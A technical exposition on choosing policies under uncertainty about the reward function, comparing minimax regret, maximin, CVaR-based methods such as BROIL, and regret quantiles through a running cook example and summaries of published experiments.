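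Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the two goals conflict in 1% of training levels, and training stops within 0.01 of the best average return. By the first theorem, training may produce a policy that always pursues the wrong goal. If pursuing the wrong goal can reduce the return by more than 0.5 in every level after training, that policy can lose more than 0.5 on average. By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the minimum loses at most 0.01 in any mixture of levels.

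In these theorems, the policy can see which level it is in, so the agent in effect learns T before acting. A policy that exactly maximised average return would therefore be optimal in every level with positive probability in training. Minimax regret helps because real training is inexact, and large errors in rare levels lower the average only slightly. If the agent can't fully observe the level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that allows for the regret no single policy can avoid. In their grid-world experiments, regret-based training was more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, though the agent still sometimes pursued the wrong goal.

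They assume that the designer can supply the correct reward in the rare levels where the goals conflict, and they suggest that future work treat the goal as uncertain there. The teacher would then have to choose which regret to maximise. If the student can see the level, the teacher should use regret under R-bar, because training can't reduce the value of perfect information. A teacher that used Bayesian regret could keep returning to levels like T2, where even a perfect student has a Bayesian regret of 0.4. Those are the levels in which to ask an expert for a demonstration. If the student can't see the level, the teacher should use Bayesian regret, because training against regret under R-bar could produce the policy that chooses a with probability 1/2, whose worst-case Bayesian regret is 0.9.

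## Protecting against the worst-case reward function

The mean-reward policy depends on the posterior, and the cook's probability of 0.6 rests on one answer and some guesswork. Another cook could defend 0.45 or 0.75 from the same conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory. An agent that trusts no single posterior can drop the probabilities and consider how badly each policy could do across a set of reward functions. This section assumes that the agent knows the transition model and is uncertain only about the reward function.

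### Maximin value and minimax regret

There are two common ways to do this. A maximin policy has the highest guaranteed value:

max over π of min over R of V(π; R, T)

A minimax regret policy has the smallest worst-case regret over the same set:

min over π of max over R of [V*(R) − V(π; R, T)]

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases. The cook's problem is one such case because the best dish is worth 10 under both R1 and R2, so both criteria choose the omelette, c.

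Now subtract 10 from every reward in R2.

| Action | Value under R1 | Value under shifted R2 | Lowest value | Worst-case regret over R1 and shifted R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (fish) | 10 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| b (meat) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| c (omelette) | 5.5 | −4.5 | −4.5 | 4.5 |

The maximin choice is now meat. If we add 10 instead of subtracting it, the maximin choice is fish. The guest would make the same choices in every version, so the cook could not tell which one is right by observing the guest. Regret is also the same in every version, although multiplying R2 by a constant would change it.

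Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe a planner deciding how much electricity generation to build, who may face one future in which homes heat with hydrogen. The planner's decision doesn't affect the high cost of hydrogen infrastructure, but under a maximin rule that cost could determine how many power stations to build.

They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The expected cost was 0.343 for maximin and 0.329 for minimax regret. Choosing the option with the lowest average cost, the best possible rule here, gave 0.325. The expected cost of minimax regret was about 1% higher than that, and that of maximin about 5% higher. Equal probabilities favour minimax regret, though, because it treats the scenarios alike.

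### The least favourable prior

Minimax regret uses no probabilities, but a minimax regret policy is still a mean-reward policy for some prior. Let q be any prior over the set of reward functions, and let BR(π, q) be the Bayesian regret of π under q. The worst-case regret of π is the largest BR(π, q) over all priors. BR(π, q) is an average of regrets, so it can't exceed the worst-case regret, and it equals the worst-case regret when q puts all its probability on the worst reward function for π.

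BR(π, q) is linear in q, and it is also linear in the policy's visit counts. If the agent can randomise, the achievable visit counts form a closed, bounded, convex set. The priors over a finite set of reward functions do too. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then lets us swap the order:

min over π of max over q of BR(π, q) = max over q of min over π of BR(π, q)

The left side is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. On the right, the inner minimum is the Bayesian regret of the mean-reward policy for q, which equals the value of perfect information under q. So the smallest worst-case regret equals the minimum Bayesian regret under the prior that makes that minimum largest. Such a prior is called least favourable. The equality also holds for infinite sets of reward functions if they are closed and bounded.

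A minimax regret policy minimises Bayesian regret under a least favourable prior, so it must be optimal for that prior's mean reward. This is because its Bayesian regret under that prior is at most its worst-case regret, which equals the lowest Bayesian regret that any policy can have under that prior.

For the cook, every prior that gives R1 a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 is least favourable, because the value of perfect information peaks at 4.5 in that range. The cook's posterior of 0.6 lies outside it, so the mean-reward policy serves fish. The minimax regret policy serves the omelette, as would a cook who thought the odds were about even.

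### Ties and coin tosses

A policy can be optimal for the least favourable mean reward without being a minimax regret policy. Suppose the cook has run out of eggs and can only make fish or meat. The least favourable prior is then 0.5, and fish, meat and any mixture of the two all have a mean reward of 5. But fish alone and meat alone each have a worst-case regret of 10, while choosing between them with a fair coin has a worst-case regret of 5. An ordinary planner given this mean reward would probably return one of the two pure policies. The agent has to pick, from the tied policies, one whose regret doesn't exceed the minimax level under any reward function in the set.

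If the agent can't randomise, the choice with the smallest worst-case regret may not maximise mean reward under any prior. Suppose the omelette is worth 4.8 instead of 5.5. It still has the smallest worst-case regret of the three dishes, 5.2, but at every probability of R1 either fish or meat has a mean reward of at least 5, so the omelette isn't optimal under any prior. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three scenarios in which the deterministic minimax regret choice has a worst-case regret of 4. Tossing a coin to choose between the other two options would lower it to 2.5.

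Randomising can greatly reduce worst-case regret in real problems. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, uses data on juvenile offenders in Utah, 11% of whom judges had sentenced to confinement. Of those confined, 23% committed no new offence within two years, compared with 41% of the others. Nobody knows how either group would have fared under the other sentence. Regret here is the shortfall in the share of offenders who commit no new offence, compared with the better of the two sentences. With no assumptions about the unobserved outcomes, the worst-case regret is 0.45 for confining everyone and 0.55 for confining no one. By Manski's formula, confining a random 55% lowers the worst-case regret to 0.25.

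The coin helps only because regret is averaged over the toss. After the toss, the cook without eggs has served either fish or meat and may still lose 10. A lottery over prison sentences also raises objections that no regret calculation includes. But refusing to randomise has a further drawback when someone else controls what the decision maker can learn. In the treatment choices that *Identification Design* (2025) studies, that person can make any treatment the minimax-regret choice if the decision maker doesn't randomise. Once the decision maker can randomise, that person can no longer bring about every choice.

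### What becomes of the evidence

Savage called the maximin rule "ultrapessimistic" in 1951 because it could lead people to ignore any amount of relevant evidence. This can happen to the cook if we add a third candidate, R3, under which the guest has no appetite and fish and meat are worth 0 and an omelette 0.1. Suppose the cook can first ask which main dish the guest prefers, and a guest of type R1 or R2 names the right one 90% of the time. Serving whatever the guest names is worth 9 under R1 and R2 but 0 under R3. Always serving the omelette guarantees 0.1, so the maximin cook serves it regardless of the answer.

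Minimax regret sensibly favours serving the named dish, which has a regret of 1 under R1 and R2 and 0.1 under R3, whereas the omelette has a worst-case regret of 4.5. Manski reports a similar result for clinical trials. With equal numbers of patients on each treatment, the minimax regret rule is close to choosing whichever treatment did better in the trial, while the maximin choice does not depend on the results.

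But the cook must settle on the plan before asking. A cook who waits for the answer and then minimises worst-case regret over the same three reward functions will make an omelette every time, because the answer rules none of them out. Even an answer that is right 99.9% of the time would make no difference. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) gives axioms for a version of minimax regret that avoids such reversals of plan.

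The minimax choice also depends heavily on which candidates are included. If R3 is replaced with a guest who hates eggs, for whom fish and meat are worth 8 and the omelette −10, a cook who randomises to minimise worst-case regret serves the omelette only 27% of the time, however improbable this guest is. A candidate with a probability of 0.001 would hardly affect the mean-reward policy. Anderson and Zachary prove that when a decision consists of n continuous quantities and the costs are suitably convex, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax choice. They conclude that planners often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

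As a middle course, an agent can consider a set of posteriors and choose the policy whose largest Bayesian regret over that set is smallest. If the probability of R1 could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, the largest Bayesian regrets are 5 for fish, 7 for meat and 4.5 for the omelette, so the cook serves the omelette. If the lower limit rises to 0.58, the figure for fish drops to 4.2 and the cook serves fish. This criterion gives the mean-reward policy when the set contains a single posterior, and the minimax-regret policy when it contains all possible posteriors.

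*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) goes further by giving each probability distribution a weight, which multiplies its expected regret. After each observation, the agent multiplies the weights by the likelihoods and rescales them so that the largest is 1. Suppose the cook starts with a weight of 1 on each of R1 and R2, and can't randomise. An answer of "fish" has probability 0.6 under R1 and 0.4 under R2, so one such answer lowers R2's weight to 0.67. The worst-case weighted regret is then 6.7 for fish and 4.5 for the omelette, so the cook still chooses the omelette. A second such answer lowers R2's weight to 0.44 and the worst case for fish to 4.4, and the cook switches to fish. A cook who maximised mean reward from an even prior would have switched after the first answer. As evidence accumulates from a stable source, the weighted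 rule converges to maximising expected reward. For an agent that distrusts its prior but trusts its likelihoods, this seems a better form of caution than discarding the evidence.

### When an option nobody takes changes the choice

In 1954, the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that, under minimax regret, adding an option the agent never takes can change which of the others it picks. People still argue about this objection. Suppose the kitchen adds a dish d, worth −5 under R1 and 20 under R2.

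| Action | Value under R1 | Value under R2 | Mean value | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 | Worst-case regret over R1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| b | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| c | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| d | −5 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

Adding d makes a cook who can't randomise switch from the omelette to meat. Nobody orders d, and neither guest's taste has changed, but d raises the benchmark under R2 from 10 to 20, which increases the regret of every other dish there. The mean values of a, b and c stay the same, and the mean-reward policy still serves fish.

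A cook who can randomise would serve d four times in seven and fish otherwise, so d isn't irrelevant for that cook. But a dish that is never served can still change what the randomising cook does. If d is worth −20 under R1 and 12 under R2, the cook never serves it, but goes from always serving the omelette to serving meat 20% of the time. This happens because adding d changes the least favourable prior. Without d, any probability of R1 between 0.45 and 0.55 was least favourable, and with d only 0.45 is. Since this prior depends on which dishes are on the menu, it can't be a belief about the guest.

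Every regret-based rule except averaging can change its ranking of two options when the value of a third changes. Anderson and Zachary consider rules that minimise some continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets, with at least three options. They prove that if such a rule always ranks two options the same way whatever a third is worth, it must minimise expected regret for some fixed probabilities. The idea is that making the third option better under one reward function can add the same amount to the regrets of the other two. Their ranking must stay the same after every such addition, and only a weighted sum guarantees that.

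Menu dependence can also produce cycles. Suppose fish is worth 0, 2 and 1 to three possible guests, meat is worth 1, 0 and 2, and the omelette is worth 2, 1 and 0. When only two dishes are on offer, the minimax-regret choice is fish over meat, meat over the omelette, and the omelette over fish.

Anderson and Zachary show that if an option is strictly the best in even one scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitable extra option. This is a practical concern because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret to choose which network projects to start, and firms that propose projects could have an interest in the result. Measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one makes this manipulation harder.

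### The defence, and what each rule gives up

Manski replies that Chernoff only reported a feeling that a reasonable rule should ignore undesirable options and gave no argument for it. Amartya Sen had argued in 1993 that no such axiom is compelling apart from the context of the decision. Manski judges a violation of the axiom by whether it lowers welfare. He notes that a unique minimax regret choice is never dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good under every reward function and better under at least one.

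That is true of the cook, who picks an undominated dish from both menus. But fish, meat and the omelette are all undominated on both menus, and, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* says, the hard part is choosing among undominated actions. Manski's reply also leaves open what happens when someone else can add to the menu, where the loss of welfare could be real. In an MDP with a fixed set of actions, the menu consists of all policies and nobody is adding to it, so the objection matters less in practice. Still, giving a robot a new action may change its behaviour even in places where it never uses that action.

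Maximin avoids menu dependence but violates the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the cook's choice between fish and meat counts, and otherwise the waiter brings meat. Without the coin, a cook using maximin is indifferent between the two dishes, since each guarantees 0. With the coin, choosing fish guarantees 5 on average and choosing meat still guarantees 0, so the cook prefers fish. Under minimax regret, both choices have a worst-case regret of 5 and the cook stays indifferent. In Halpern and Leung's comparison of the axioms, maximising expected utility satisfies both requirements, while maximin and minimax regret each satisfy one.

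Researchers have since studied which weaker form of menu independence minimax regret satisfies. Hayashi (2008) gave axioms for regret-based choice, and *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) brought several such models into one framework. One axiom in this literature is that a new option can't affect the choice among the old ones if, under every reward function, some existing option is at least as good. Adding bread worth 3 to either guest would therefore not affect the choice among the existing options.

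Stoye also uses the failures of menu independence that Chernoff objected to as a way to identify ambiguity. On this view, a cook whose choice changes when d appears shows that no single probability guides the decision. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* builds on Stoye's axioms and also starts with choices from menus, because a single ranking of all options can't represent minimax regret.

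These axioms describe what an agent commits to by using minimax regret, but they don't oblige it to do so. An agent that trusts its posterior has no reason to give up menu independence.

### Computing a minimax regret policy

The computation is easy for a short list of candidate reward functions, such as a few hundred posterior samples. The agent solves one MDP per candidate to find V*(R), then solves a single linear programme for the visit counts that minimise the largest shortfall.

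The problem is harder when the set of possible reward functions is continuous, such as when each reward has only an upper and a lower bound. Regret is convex in the reward function, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set, but with 50 rewards there are 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. Lazzati and Metelli note that the problem is computationally hard in general because it involves maximising a convex function. Dynamic programming fails much as it does for uncertain transition models, because it would let the adversary pick a new reward function at every step.

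Regan and Boutilier get around the number of corners by generating them as needed:

1. Find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over a short list of reward functions.
2. Search the whole set for the reward function under which this policy has the most regret.
3. If that regret is no higher than the figure from step 1, stop. Otherwise add the reward function to the list and repeat.

If the cook's list starts with R1 alone, step 1 gives fish, with no regret. Step 2 finds R2, under which fish has a regret of 10. With both on the list, step 1 gives the omelette, with a maximum regret of 4.5, and step 2 finds no reward function under which its regret is higher.

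In practice, few reward functions end up on the list. Most of the computing time goes to step 2, a mixed-integer programme with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. In tests on random MDPs with five actions, computing time grew faster than the number of states, and Regan and Boutilier judged the exact method feasible only for small problems. They also let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, which turns step 2 into a linear programme. The resulting error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%. However, the approximation can only understate the worst case, so an agent that uses it loses the guarantee that is the main reason for using minimax regret.

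### Using regret to choose questions

When the worst-case regret is too high, the agent can ask a person about the reward function. Regan and Boutilier use questions of the form "is this reward at least b?" Each answer halves the interval for one reward. A simple strategy is to ask about the reward with the widest interval. They prefer to multiply each interval's width by how often either the current policy or the adversary's policy visits that state-action pair, and ask about the reward with the largest product. This avoids questions about rewards that neither policy collects, which can't affect the current policy's worst-case regret.

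On 20 random MDPs with 10 states and five actions, this strategy found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. It found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50. The agent had learned the parts of the reward function that affected the decision but little about the function overall. By the end, the intervals still had 68% of their original total width, compared with 16% for the strategy that always asked about the widest one.

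A larger test, with 90 states and 10 actions, involved dividing computing resources between two servers. Each answer here can require a lengthy simulation, so it is important to ask few questions. Using the fractional approximation, the agent brought regret almost to zero within 200 questions and asked about only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. Questions guided by maximin policies covered 68% of the pairs and worked less well. On the random MDPs, the regret-based method even achieved higher guaranteed values than the maximin method after the first few questions, because it asked better questions.

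Worst-case reasoning is a poor guide to choosing which question to ask. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, tested it on an agent bidding in simultaneous auctions, with up to 81 possible decisions and 16 outcomes. One strategy chose the question that would reduce minimax regret the most under its least helpful answer. In the smaller version, which had 27 decisions, this strategy stalled after at most five questions in every run, because each remaining question had at least one answer that would not lower minimax regret. At that point, the guaranteed upper bound on regret averaged 0.8, with utilities between 0 and 1.

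A strategy that maximised the expected improvement, assuming that all remaining utility functions were equally likely, did much better. The guarantee fell below 0.1 within 20 questions, while the true regret was under 0.1 after five questions and close to zero after 20. In a flight-booking test, where users' utilities clustered around typical values, a rough prior that reflected this clustering brought the true regret to zero within four questions in every run.

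The probabilities in this method affect only which question the agent asks next. If they are wrong, the agent asks more questions than necessary, but its guarantee still holds as long as the answers are truthful and the true utility function lies within the original bounds.

Neither set of experiments included the mean-reward policy. In Wang and Boutilier's auctions, the simulated users' utilities were drawn uniformly and their answers contained no errors, so after any series of answers the correct posterior is uniform within the remaining bounds. The mean-reward policy would plan with the midpoint of each interval. At any stage, its average true regret could not have exceeded that of the minimax regret decision, although its maximum regret might have been higher.

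## Limiting the chance of a very bad result

A cook who fully trusts the probability of 0.6 may still hesitate to serve fish. Fish has the highest mean value, but there is a 40% chance that the guest gets nothing from the meal. The cook can keep the posterior, which a minimax regret agent drops, and use its probabilities for the bad cases to give the worst ones extra weight. As before, the agent knows the transition model.

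### Value at risk and CVaR

The value at risk (VaR) of a policy, at a given confidence level, is the highest value that the policy reaches with at least that posterior probability. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the policy's average value over a stated worst fraction of candidate reward functions. In both measures, the policy's value under each reward function is already an average over the random transitions.

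| Action | Mean value | VaR, 55% confidence | VaR, 70% confidence | CVaR, worst 40% | CVaR, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (fish) | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| b (meat) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| c (omelette) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

For fish, the worst 80% of cases are the 40% where it is worth 0 and another 40% where it is worth 10, so the average is 5.

VaR does not depend on how bad the cases beyond the cut-off are. If fish could poison a guest of type R2 and had a reward of −1,000 for that guest, its VaR at 55% confidence would still be 10, but its CVaR over the worst 40% would fall to −1,000. VaR is also harder to optimise than CVaR. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, point out that maximising VaR in an MDP with uncertain rewards is NP-hard, whereas maximising CVaR is a convex problem.

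Few people want to ignore everything except the worst cases, so a common compromise is to maximise

λ × mean value + (1 − λ) × CVaR

where λ, between 0 and 1, is now the weight on the mean. With CVaR over the worst 40%, fish scores 6λ and the omelette 5.5. The cook serves fish only if λ is above about 0.92, so even a small weight on the bad cases changes the decision.

### Why the mean reward no longer settles the choice

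Unlike the average, VaR and CVaR are not linear in the reward, so the choice depends on more than R-bar. A cook who was certain that fish was worth 6 and the omelette 5.5 would serve fish for any λ, but a cook with the same means and the original uncertainty might not.

It also starts to matter whether the agent applies the measure to value or to regret. When applied to regret, CVaR averages over the largest regrets, since those are the worst cases. As with maximin and minimax regret, the two versions can disagree, but they agree for the cook because the best value is 10 under both R1 and R2.

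CVaR is still related to the mean. CVaR over the worst fraction q equals the lowest mean value across all posteriors that multiply each candidate's probability by at most 1/q. For q = 0.8, the probability of R1 can lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.75, and fish has its lowest mean value at 0.5. For q = 0.4, every posterior qualifies, so a cook who looks only at CVaR follows maximin. When choosing between fish and the omelette, a cook who uses the weighted sum chooses as a mean-reward cook would with a probability of 0.6λ for R1. At λ = 0.92 this is 0.55, the point at which the mean-reward policy switches from the omelette to fish. Someone watching this choice could not tell whether the cook was cautious or pessimistic about the guest.

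### Planning for the worst sample

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed a cautious planner for the robot that might meet lava. They rejected maximising expected reward because it amounts to planning with the posterior mean reward, which ignores the robot's uncertainty. Their planner instead samples reward functions from the posterior and looks for the path with the highest worst-case reward across those samples.

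They tried two versions. One uses the worst sample for the whole path, and the other uses the worst sample at each step, so that one sample can set the reward for grass and another the reward for lava. The second is more conservative and also worked better. They suspect this is because the posterior samples were only approximate. With a separate minimum at each step, one sample that penalises lava is enough to keep the robot away from it, whereas a single minimum for the path needs one sample that is pessimistic about every type of terrain at once.

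A worst-case planner also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to one candidate reward function can change the maximin choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the starting state, the average features of the training environment, and a measure of the total reward available across all paths. The average training features worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training map.

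In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' experiments, the designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simpler versions, the robot could recognise each terrain type. In the harder ones, it saw only 50 noisy numbers per cell, with no label for lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the designer's reward literally, though both did much worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier. The experiments measured only the share of runs that touched lava, so a robot that never left the start would have scored perfectly. They acknowledge that the cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

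Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, measured how much reward is lost through caution by comparing a mean-reward planner with four cautious ones on 12-by-12 grids. Two of the cautious planners subtracted the variance of each state's reward, multiplied by 1 or by 100, from its mean. The other two used the worst of 10 or 100 reward samples at each state. The planner with the smaller variance penalty had the lowest regret and the lowest variance of the four. But while the agent was still unsure of the reward function, even this planner took very safe routes and collected much less true reward than the mean-reward planner. It caught up only when the agent had almost identified the reward function, by which time the mean-reward planner was also close to optimal. The agent stays where it is certain of the reward and neglects its goal, a problem Liampas calls "blindness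 to success".

Both kinds of planner have defects that CVaR avoids. A variance penalty can favour an option that is worse in one case and better in none. Fish has a mean value of 6 and a variance of 24, so with a coefficient of 1 it scores 6 − 24 = −18. An empty plate is worth 0 to either guest, so the cook would serve that instead. A planner that uses the worst of n samples becomes more cautious as n grows, so a faster computer that draws more samples makes the robot more cautious. A reward function with probability 0.01 appears in 10 samples about 10% of the time and in 100 samples about 63% of the time.

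### BROIL, step by step

Brown and colleagues' method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), finds the policy with the best weighted sum of mean and CVaR.

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior and give each the probability pᵢ = 1/N.
2. Describe the policy by its discounted visit counts, subject to the flow equations. The policy's value under the i-th reward function, Vᵢ, is then linear in the counts.
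3. Write CVaR over the worst fraction q as the maximum over σ of σ − (1/q) Σ pᵢ max(0, σ − Vᵢ).
4. Choose the visit counts and σ together to maximise λ Σ pᵢVᵢ + (1 − λ) × the expression in step 3.
5. In each state, take each action with probability proportional to its visit count.

σ is a threshold, and the formula subtracts from it the average shortfall below it, divided by the tail's probability. For fish and the worst 80%, the best threshold is 10 and the result is 10 − (0.4 × 10)/0.8 = 5, as in the table. Step 4 is a linear programme with one extra variable for σ and one for each sample's shortfall. At λ = 1 it reduces to planning with the mean reward. Solving it for a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop, excluding the time to sample the posterior.

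BROIL can also measure the policy against the demonstrator, by replacing Vᵢ with Vᵢ minus the demonstrator's value under the same reward function. Brown and colleagues call the policy's shortfall against the demonstrator baseline regret, which is negative when the policy does better. The change doesn't affect how the mean part of the objective ranks policies, because it subtracts the same constant from each, but it does affect which cases count as the worst. The same programme could handle regret against the best policy by subtracting V*(Rᵢ) instead, but the agent would have to solve one more planning problem per sample.

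### What BROIL did in its two tests

In the first test, a factory owner decides in each of four stages of a machine's life whether to replace its parts. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheaper on average, but the chance of a very high cost grows as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions and took CVaR over the worst 1%, which is only 20 of them. The mean-reward policy never replaced anything. The policy for λ = 0 sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Intermediate weights gave up a little average return for a large improvement in CVaR.

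The second test used a grid of white and red cells and a single demonstration, which stayed on white cells and left by the exit. The demonstration did not show how bad the red cells were, or what to do in the part of the grid it never visited. The test used 2,000 posterior samples and calculated CVaR over the worst 5% of cases. The mean-reward policy took a shortcut through red cells. The route of a cautious policy depended on the benchmark. The policy optimised only for the CVaR of baseline regret avoided red cells completely, while the one optimised only for the CVaR of value cut through one red cell, because some of the worst samples made white cells almost as bad as red ones, so a long walk was the main danger.

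BROIL had a higher mean and CVaR than two earlier methods, one that planned for a worst-case reward function and one that imitated the demonstrator as randomly as the data allowed. But Brown and colleagues evaluated all the policies on the posterior samples rather than on a hidden true reward function. The comparison therefore confirms that the linear programme optimises its intended objective, but doesn't show whether a user would be happier with the result.

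### Larger problems

A linear programme needs a list of states and a known transition model. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements with a method called PG-BROIL. It runs the current policy, scores the resulting trajectories under every sampled reward function, and finds the threshold σ. It then adjusts the policy to raise a weighted average of the rewards, in which a sample's weight is its probability times

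- λ + (1 − λ)/q if the current policy's value under it is at or below σ;
- λ otherwise.

With λ = 0.5 and q = 0.05, a reward function in the tail gets 21 times the weight of an equally probable one outside it. The weights change as the policy improves, because different reward functions enter the tail.

When the agent started with a known distribution over rewards, lower values of λ made it more careful, as intended. In one navigation task, crossing a grey area was worth 5 on average but had a 5% chance of losing 500. The robot drove straight through when λ was high and went around when it was low. Very low values made training unstable, and the λ = 0 policy had a worse mean and CVaR than the λ = 0.2 policy.

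Three other tests gave the agent a few preferences between demonstrations. The table compares PG-BROIL with a method that plans for the posterior mean reward.

| Task and measure | Mean-reward method | PG-BROIL | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting rubbish: pieces collected | 1.6 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Collecting rubbish: steps in forbidden area | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Robot arm: steps at target | 94.5 | 102.0 | 0.15 |
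| Robot arm: steps in uncertain area | 13.5 | 1.7 | 0.15 |
| Boxing game: hits scored minus hits taken | 1.6 | 23.9 | 0.3 |

The cautious agent did better even on the task itself. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the average over the posterior, because the experimenters scored each policy on one true reward function they had chosen. In the rubbish task, staying in the white area was correlated with the preferred demonstrations but was not the reason they were preferred, and the posterior mean gave it about as much weight as picking up rubbish. Caution helped there because the posterior mean was misleading. Javed and colleagues also reported results for the rubbish and boxing tasks at the best value of λ, which a user would not know in advance. The arm and boxing results come from only three training runs each.

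### Caution that fades as data arrive

An agent that plans for the worst 10% of cases becomes less cautious as it learns, because its worst cases become less bad. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) works out how fast this happens when the rewards are known and the transition model is uncertain. The agent in the paper applies CVaR separately at every step, much like the planner that picks a new worst sample for each state. With N observations, its estimate of a policy's value is too low by an amount proportional to 1/√N, which halves with four times as much data. The estimate also has random error of the same order.

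For one action whose mean reward has a Gaussian posterior, CVaR is the posterior mean minus a multiple of the posterior standard deviation. The multiple is 0.80 for the worst 50% of cases, 1.75 for the worst 10% and 2.67 for the worst 1%. The standard deviation and the resulting penalty both shrink like 1/√N.

Wang and Zhou also study a bandit problem in which the agent is unsure of the rewards. For CVaR over the worst 10%, their algorithm draws ten possible rewards for each action, keeps the lowest, and takes the action whose lowest draw is highest. For a risk-neutral agent, it makes one draw per action, which is standard Thompson sampling. They bound Bayesian risk regret, the total shortfall in CVaR relative to the action with the highest CVaR under the current posterior. The bound grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds, but it is roughly inversely proportional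 to the tail fraction, so the guarantee is weaker for a more cautious agent. Because this regret is measured against the best cautious choice given current beliefs, an agent could have none and still choose the wrong action under the true reward function.

### Minimising a high quantile of regret

Petrik and colleagues use "Bayesian regret" to mean a quantile of regret, its value at risk at confidence 1 − δ. The cook minimises this quantile by choosing fish at 55% confidence, where it is 0, and the omelette at 70%, where it is 4.5.

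Randomising can lower this quantile even when it doesn't change average regret. Suppose two actions have independent, normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Choosing either one gives an average regret of 0.56 and a 90% quantile of 1.81. Tossing a fair coin between them gives the same average regret but lowers the quantile to 1.16. This is because regret is averaged over the toss before the quantile is taken, as with minimax regret, so an agent that tosses a coin always loses half the gap between the two values, rather than either nothing or the whole gap.

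The exact quantile is hard to minimise because it involves the maximum of many correlated quantities, one for each action. Petrik and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound, with an algorithm called BRMOB. They assume a Gaussian posterior, so each action's advantage over a policy π is also Gaussian, with some mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ that depend on π. They then look for a multiplier ν such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most the largest value of μₐ + νσₐ over all actions. There are two ways to get one:

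- Allow each of the k actions to exceed its limit with probability δ/k, so that the total probability of any excess is at most δ. The multiplier then grows slowly with the number of actions.
- Find a region that contains the d unknown reward parameters with probability 1 − δ, and take the worst point in it. This multiplier grows with d and does not depend on the number of actions.

At 90% confidence, the first multiplier is 2.33 with ten actions and 3.09 with a hundred. The second is 2.79 with four parameters, so the better bound depends on the problem. BRMOB uses the smaller multiplier and finds the randomised policy that minimises the largest μₐ + νσₐ, a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly. It can then divide δ unequally among the actions, solve again, and keep the policy with the best guarantee. For the two actions above, it chooses the coin toss and guarantees 1.16, exactly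 the true quantile.

Petrik and colleagues also prove a lower bound for an agent that picks one action when the alternatives are independent and look alike. This bound grows with the number of actions at the same rate as the first upper bound, so in such cases no analysis could improve the upper bound by more than a constant factor.

### The case against penalising uncertainty

The usual cautious rule for learning from logged data is to choose the action with the highest lower confidence bound (LCB), which is the posterior mean of the action's reward minus β times its standard deviation. This rule is optimal for choosing a single action if the posterior is Gaussian and the agent wants to maximise a low quantile of its reward. Petrik and colleagues argue that it is the wrong rule for minimising regret, because an action with little uncertainty also has little chance of turning out to be the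 best.

Suppose a menu has one dish that is certainly worth 0 and ten untried dishes whose values are independent, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. An LCB cook with β slightly above 2 serves the safe dish. At least one of the untried dishes is probably very good, so the 90% quantile of this cook's regret is about 4.3. The mean-reward policy serves any one of the untried dishes, and the 90% quantile of its regret is about 3.0.

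Petrik and colleagues prove a general version of this example, in which the untried actions have a mean of β standard deviations, so that the LCB rule only just prefers the safe action. Their threshold for β contains an algebra slip, but correcting it doesn't change their conclusion. With ten actions and 90% confidence, the proof works for any β above about 2.5, and FlatOPO, the LCB algorithm they criticise, would use 10.7.

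A penalty can therefore do harm, but it does not always. In the original kitchen, fish has a standard deviation of 4.9, so any β above about 0.1 leads the cook to serve the omelette, which is the best choice at 70% confidence but not at 55%. Neither the mean-reward policy nor a penalty on uncertainty is guaranteed to minimise a given quantile of regret.

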